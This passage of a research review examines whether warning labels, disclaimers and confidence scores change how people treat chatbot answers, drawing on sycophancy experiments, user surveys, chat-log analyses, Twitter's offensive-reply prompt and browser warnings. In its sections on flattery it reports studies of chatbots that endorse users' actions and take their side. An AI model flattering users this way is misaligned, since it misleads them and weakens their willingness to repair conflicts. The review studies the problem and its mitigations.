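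The charts did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI (59% of the time without them and 57% with them). They did make the system harder to use, lowering its usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100.

### Labels about flattery

Chatbots tend to agree with users and approve of their actions, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single exchange with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. The Decoder reports that telling participants whether the advice came from a person or an AI did not change its influence.

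An output check for hallucination could easily miss flattery, because "you had every right to be annoyed" isn't clearly a false claim. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested three labels on 2,610 people. Each person discussed a real conflict from their own life with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. The label stayed in a banner above the chat throughout. The first label said only that the chatbot was AI, much like the disclosures that some laws require. The second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong. The third also said that this could harm relationships and well-being.

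The label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The table shows the effects of the other two labels, in standard deviations, compared with no label.

| | May flatter you | May flatter you, and this does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
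| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

For both labels, the first four effects are statistically significant and the last two are not. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between how people perceive the AI and how much it influences them. They warn that labels could give a false sense of protection.

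The gap may be smaller than the title implies. The labels reduced people's belief that they were in the right by almost as much as they reduced the chatbot's perceived objectivity, though only the drop in perceived objectivity was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would matter. The data are compatible with a reduction of up to 0.19 or 0.20 in people's belief that they were right, so a worthwhile benefit remains possible. The evidence that the labels failed is stronger for people's intentions to repair the conflict, which the longest label probably raised by no more than 0.09.

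All participants talked to the flattering chatbot. Without a group that received more balanced advice, the experiment can't show how much of the harm from flattery the labels prevented. It also can't show whether a label would make people dismiss justified reassurance from a chatbot.

Some other evidence suggests that warnings about flattery have limited power. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment on political discussions in which labels did not stop a flattering AI from making people overconfident. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who update their beliefs perfectly rationally. According to PPC Land, warning these users did not fully protect them from becoming confident in false beliefs. They don't overlook or forget warnings, so inattention can't fully explain why warnings fall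 short. The simulation is a theoretical argument, though, and real users may behave differently.

### Why trust can fall while decisions stay the same

People can know that a system makes mistakes without knowing which of its answers are wrong. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, over 80% of the people who used the AI said they had noticed errors. They estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, yet they still followed much of its wrong advice. In the first experiment, the group with no information about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate best but followed its wrong advice most often.

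A chatbot's arguments can also remain persuasive after people lose some trust in it. For example, a chatbot might tell a user that their anger at a friend is understandable because the friend was late three times and never apologised. A label may convince the user that the chatbot is biased in their favour, but the friend's behaviour is still a reason for anger. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may also work through feelings, since their labels did not make people feel less understood or cared for. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users but doubt that they have been flattered themselves.

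People may also heed a warning more readily when it supports what they already think. That would explain why the political warning, which gave people a reason to keep a view they already held, changed the outcome, while the flattery label had little effect when it gave people a reason to give up a comfortable view of their own conduct. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this is only a possible explanation.

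Behaviour can also change when opinions do not. In the classroom experiment, the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much students trusted the tutor or how helpful they found it, although it may have reduced the marks they lost. A company that surveys users' trust after adding a notice could therefore conclude that the notice works when it changes no decisions, or drop a notice that does change them.

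### Warnings about toxic responses

The experiments above concern answers that might mislead people, so they are poor evidence about warnings for abusive or upsetting text. A toxicity warning is meant to let people avoid the text or prepare for it, rather than check it against another source, so it must appear before they read the response.

A test of such a warning would need to measure whether people chose to open the response and how distressed they felt while waiting to read it and afterwards. Measures of trust in the chatbot and agreement with its advice would not capture either outcome.

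### From a permanent notice to a triggered one

A warning triggered by a score appears on only some answers, so people can treat those answers differently. Most of the experiments here kept the quality of the answers constant, so even if the notice had varied, they could not have shown whether a warning would widen the gap between people's acceptance of right answers and of wrong ones. The information about sunscreen was always correct, ChatGPT argued for the economists' view in every political conversation, and the flattering chatbot always took the user's side.

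A triggered warning could therefore still work where a permanent notice has little effect. A caution that appears after fifty answers without one gives the customer new information, while a permanent notice repeats what the customer already knows. Good results for permanent notices may not carry over to triggered warnings, because users may put too much trust in the replies that have no warning. The students in the database course saw a disclaimer on every reply, so that couldn't happen to them.

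Participants also saw each notice in only a single session, which is too short to show whether people would start to ignore it with repeated exposure. Bo, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of their disclaimer may wear off.

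## Surveys, usage records and field trials

Most people who use chatbots say they check some of the answers. In records of real conversations, users question or dispute more than a quarter of the checkable answers they reply to. Neither kind of evidence shows whether a warning would lead users to check the answers that need it. The closest field evidence comes from other settings. Most people heeded browser warnings about dangerous websites, and a prompt on Twitter cut offensive replies by about 6%, though it became less effective as people saw it repeatedly.

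### What people say about checking

In a May 2025 YouGov survey, Warren and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month how they checked a chatbot's answers. The most common methods were looking for more information online, reading the sources the chatbot gave and seeing what other people had said online. The least common were comparing several chatbots and asking the chatbot how confident it was.

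Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, similar questions about ChatGPT. Five had never used a language model. The table compares the other 187 with the US sample.

| | Always check | Sometimes check | Never check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US users | 1.4% | 94.7% | 3.9% |
| Mostly German and Swiss users | 38% | 51% | 11% |

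The surveys asked different questions, which probably explains much of the gap. The US survey asked how often people took each of seven steps, including discussing the topic with a friend, colleague or relative. The overall figure apparently combines these answers, so someone who took only one of the steps, and rarely, would count as checking sometimes, and perhaps only someone who always took all seven would count as always checking. The European sample also came partly from the researchers' own university, where people may be more careful or more eager to seem so. Some participants said they always verified answers but admitted elsewhere in the survey that they relied on ChatGPT's summaries uncritically.

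People appear much less careful in other surveys. Ryser and colleagues cite one by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on a model's output without checking it, and one by EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked. All these results could describe the same person, because someone who checks one answer in five checks "sometimes", relies on unchecked output and does not check regularly.

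A quarter of the European participants said that whether they checked an answer depended on how a mistake would affect them. Others checked only when something looked wrong. One wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me." That habit works badly for hallucinations, which are plausible by definition. An accurate warning could be especially useful to these people because it would give them a reason to check an answer that looks fine.

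About half the participants said hallucinations had not changed their trust in language models, while 20% reported a small drop and 31% a large one. Some who reported a large drop seem to have lost trust only when the survey showed them an example of a hallucination, so the figures partly reflect the effect of the survey itself.

Many people say they want to know when a chatbot is unsure. In the US survey, 79% considered this important for health questions, 77% for legal questions and 42% for role-playing and games. Yet few of them asked chatbots for a confidence level. They may not have thought to ask, or may not have believed the reply. With a displayed score, they wouldn't need to ask, but the survey can't show whether they would act on it.

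### What "85% confident" means to people

Before the survey, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people in the US, aged 16 to 29, about mock-ups of chatbot answers that carried confidence labels. The interviewees agreed that the information would be useful but disagreed about what it meant. Suppose the refund chatbot displays "85% confident" beside an answer that contains ten claims. The interviewees' readings would imply different things:

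- **The chance that the answer is correct:** there is a 15% chance that the answer is wrong.
- **The share of the answer that is correct:** one or two of the ten claims are wrong, so the answer certainly contains a mistake.
- **The share that comes from the cited source:** eight or nine claims come from the policy page, which could itself be out of date.
- **Proof of checking:** the chatbot has already verified the answer, so the customer doesn't need to.

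Several people changed how they interpreted the score during a single interview. One person took it as proof of checking, saying that a very confident chatbot must have "double-checked". Even a well-calibrated score could therefore mislead a customer who interpreted it this way and skipped the policy page.

Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high", because percentages seemed more exact. Others found a percentage vague unless the chatbot explained how it had arrived at the number. Many also wanted sources, and preferred a quoted passage to a bare link because the passage would be easier to check. One said they would probably skip the sources when in a hurry.

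Eight interviews can show that these interpretations exist but not how common they are. The mock-ups may also have prompted some of them, since one included an explanation that the confidence rating reflected the quality of the sources. Warren and colleagues recommend telling users what a score represents. For a calibrated score, the explanation could read "85 out of 100 answers with this score were correct", which would make the other interpretations less likely.

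### What people do in recorded conversations

The study by Biswas and Lin used two collections of real conversations. ShareChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users made public, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to share them. Together they supplied 489,283 pairs of an answer and the user's next message. A language model sorted those messages into four groups:

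- **Checking:** the user asks for a source, the grounds for a claim or confirmation, without offering a different answer.
- **Challenging:** the user says the answer is wrong or proposes a correction.
- **Accepting:** the user carries on without visibly doing either.
- **Not qualifying:** the answer made no checkable claim, or the user's message did not engage with it.

A message that both asked for a source and offered a correction counted as a challenge. Excluding the last group, users checked or challenged 30.3% of answers in ShareChat, 25.2% in WildChat and, as mentioned earlier, 28.7% overall. These figures are approximate because the model may have missed some checks and challenges. In a sample of its labels, a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the "checking" and "challenging" labels but only 81% of the "accepting" labels.

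The rate of challenges varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying replies, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. These conversations were more common in technical help (14%) than in writing (5%). A user's next message was a challenge 10% of the time after they accepted an answer and 35% of the time after they challenged one. Most of that difference remained when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of messages within each conversation, so it mainly reflects conversations that were argumentative throughout.

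Models already put cautions in some answers, and the records show what users did next. The table shows how the ratio of checking or challenging an answer to accepting it changed with each kind of caution. Biswas and Lin adjusted for factors such as topic, model and answer length.

| Caution in the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of uncertainty | +10% | +4% |
| Suggestion to verify | +23% | +24% |
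| Disclaimer | +47% | +67% |

This is weak evidence that the cautions caused the scrutiny. A model may add a disclaimer mostly to answers on difficult or disputed questions, which users would have questioned anyway. A model that used only features of an answer's wording, such as cautions and links, did barely better than chance at predicting whether the user would accept, check or challenge the answer (average AUROC 0.55). Nobody recorded which answers were wrong, so the data can't show whether cautions led users to question those answers rather than correct ones.

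Anthropic (2026) found that users visibly checked the work of its chatbot, Claude, less when it produced something that looked finished. The company studied 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. When Claude created a document, code or another product, users were more likely to state their goal clearly (by 14.7 percentage points) but less likely to point out missing context (5.2 points), check facts (3.7 points) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points).

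Polished work may discourage doubt, but Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Factual precision may matter less in these tasks, or users may test the code or show the document to a colleague. That colleague would not see a warning that appears only in the chat.

### What the records miss

Transcripts don't include checks that users make outside the chat. In the US survey, respondents reported searching the web and reading sources as among their most common ways to check an answer. Asking the chatbot how confident it is, which transcripts do record, was one of the rarest.

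Biswas and Lin could study only answers that got a reply. A customer who opens the refund policy, finds that the chatbot was right and then asks about baggage is counted as accepting the answer, but one who finds that it was wrong and leaves is not counted. If each of the 98,007 conversations ended with one unanswered response, the study left out about 17% of all responses. Those final answers may be the ones people were most likely to act on.

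The surveys and the records are consistent, because the US survey measures how many people check replies, while the records measure how many replies get questioned. If every user questioned 29% of replies, all of them could truthfully say that they checked sometimes. Even the 38% of European participants who said they always checked could be right if they did most of their checking outside the chat. Ryser and colleagues suggest comparing survey answers with chat logs, but researchers would also need to know what the same people did outside the chat.

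Many survey respondents said they reviewed the chatbot's sources. The usage records cast some doubt on this, because only 1.5% of the qualifying answers contained a link or another source that a reader could inspect. A larger share, 31.9%, appeared to mention research, experts or reports, although about a third of those detections may be mistaken. Some chatbots may have displayed sources that the saved conversations left out. If not, the answers often cited research or experts without giving users a source to check.

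### Twitter's prompt

Surveys and transcripts can't show what effect a warning has, because nobody withheld the warning from a random group of users. Companies that sell output checks rarely publish what users do after an output is flagged. Twitter ran a randomised trial of a warning triggered by a score, but the score was for posts that people had written, so the results apply to chatbots only by analogy.

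*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week trial with 219,052 users. When users tried to post a reply that a classifier scored as offensive, half of them saw a prompt that let them post, edit or delete it, while the other half posted as usual. Before the trial, a majority of five annotators rated 95% of a sample of flagged replies as toxic.

Users posted 69% of the flagged replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. In a sample of 100 revisions, 37 made the reply less offensive and 3 made it more so. Some revisions only replaced letters in a swear word with asterisks. In all, about 17% of prompts led to a cancelled or less offensive reply.

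Users in the prompted group posted an average of 5.80 offensive replies during the trial, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the other group. They didn't post significantly fewer replies overall. The difference is smaller than 17% because the average user saw only about two prompts in six weeks, partly because Twitter limited prompts to two a day. Prompted users also seem to have become more careful, since 12.9% fewer of them wrote a fifth flagged reply.

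The same classifier triggered the prompt and counted the offensive replies. If asterisks lowered a reply's score, part of the 6.4% could be evasion. But other people's replies to flagged posts also changed slightly, with 2.9% offensive in the prompted group and 3.1% in the other.

Users cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw the prompt and fewer on each later occasion. The decline also appeared among users who saw the same total number of prompts, so it wasn't just because persistent offenders saw more of them. People may have stopped paying attention, or they may have started to catch careless replies themselves, so that later prompts appeared mostly on replies they meant to post.

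People can judge their own angry replies by rereading them, so a prompt like Twitter's takes less effort to act on than a warning about a refund rule.

### Browser warnings

Web browsers warn people about sites that could infect their computer (malware), sites that imitate others to steal passwords (phishing), and sites whose identity the browser can't confirm (an SSL error). In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded what Firefox and Chrome users did after 25.4 million of these warnings. Each warning filled the page, and users could leave or click through to the site. The table shows how often they clicked through.

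| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Real users heeded warnings more often than laboratory studies had suggested. In two earlier studies, 55% to 80% of participants clicked through SSL warnings similar to Firefox's. In one of them, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them, for example by making them feel safe. Experiments with chatbots could also understate the effect of a warning, or overstate it if participants read more carefully than customers do.

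The differences in the table are consistent with false alarms reducing compliance. Malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, while a harmless mistake in a site's settings can trigger an SSL warning. But the warnings also differed in design and in the danger they described. Akhawe and Felt could not measure how many SSL warnings were false, and clicking through a false alarm is the right decision, so the 70.2% click-through rate doesn't show how often people put themselves at risk.

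How often a warning appears may also affect whether users click through it. The most common SSL error in Chrome, a certificate from an issuer the browser did not trust, accounted for 56% of SSL warnings, and users clicked through 82% of those. Expired certificates accounted for 18%, and users clicked through 57% of those. People may have grown used to the common warning, or an expired certificate may have surprised them more because the site had worked before.

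Part of the gap between the browsers may come from how often they repeated warnings. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt describe a user who leaves one site after a warning but continues to another site on nine separate visits. The same behaviour produces a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. A company that measures how often users ignore its chatbot's warnings could get a similarly inflated rate if the chatbot repeats a warning about something the user has already checked.

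Cautions on chatbot answers will probably affect users less than browser warnings do. A browser warning hides the site until the user makes a choice, whereas a customer can read a chatbot's answer without looking at the caution beside it.

### Habituation and false alarms

People may stop responding to warnings because they have become habituated to them or because false alarms have taught them to distrust them. A more precise check should reduce distrust, but habituation can happen even if every warning is correct. Reducing it requires showing fewer warnings or changing how they look. Katsaros and colleagues recommend changing the wording and design of prompts over time.

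The Twitter trial fits habituation better than distrust, because annotators agreed with 95% of the flags. The people who wrote the replies may have disagreed, however. Both problems may have weakened Chrome's SSL warnings. A high override rate alone doesn't show whether users are habituated, distrustful or exercising good judgment. A doctor who dismisses an alert about a drug interaction may have stopped reading alerts, or may know that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years.

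The threshold affects both problems. In the earlier example of 10,000 responses, the low threshold flags 6.7% of responses and the high threshold flags 1.9%. At the low threshold, a typical user would see a fifth warning after about 75 responses, and three or four of the five would be false alarms. At the high threshold, the fifth warning would come after about 265 responses, and only one or two would be false alarms.

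Most airline customers will never ask a refund chatbot 75 questions, so they are unlikely to get used to its warnings, though they may already ignore similar ones elsewhere. An employee who reviews 100 drafts a day would see six or seven warnings on the first day at the low threshold and about two at the high one.
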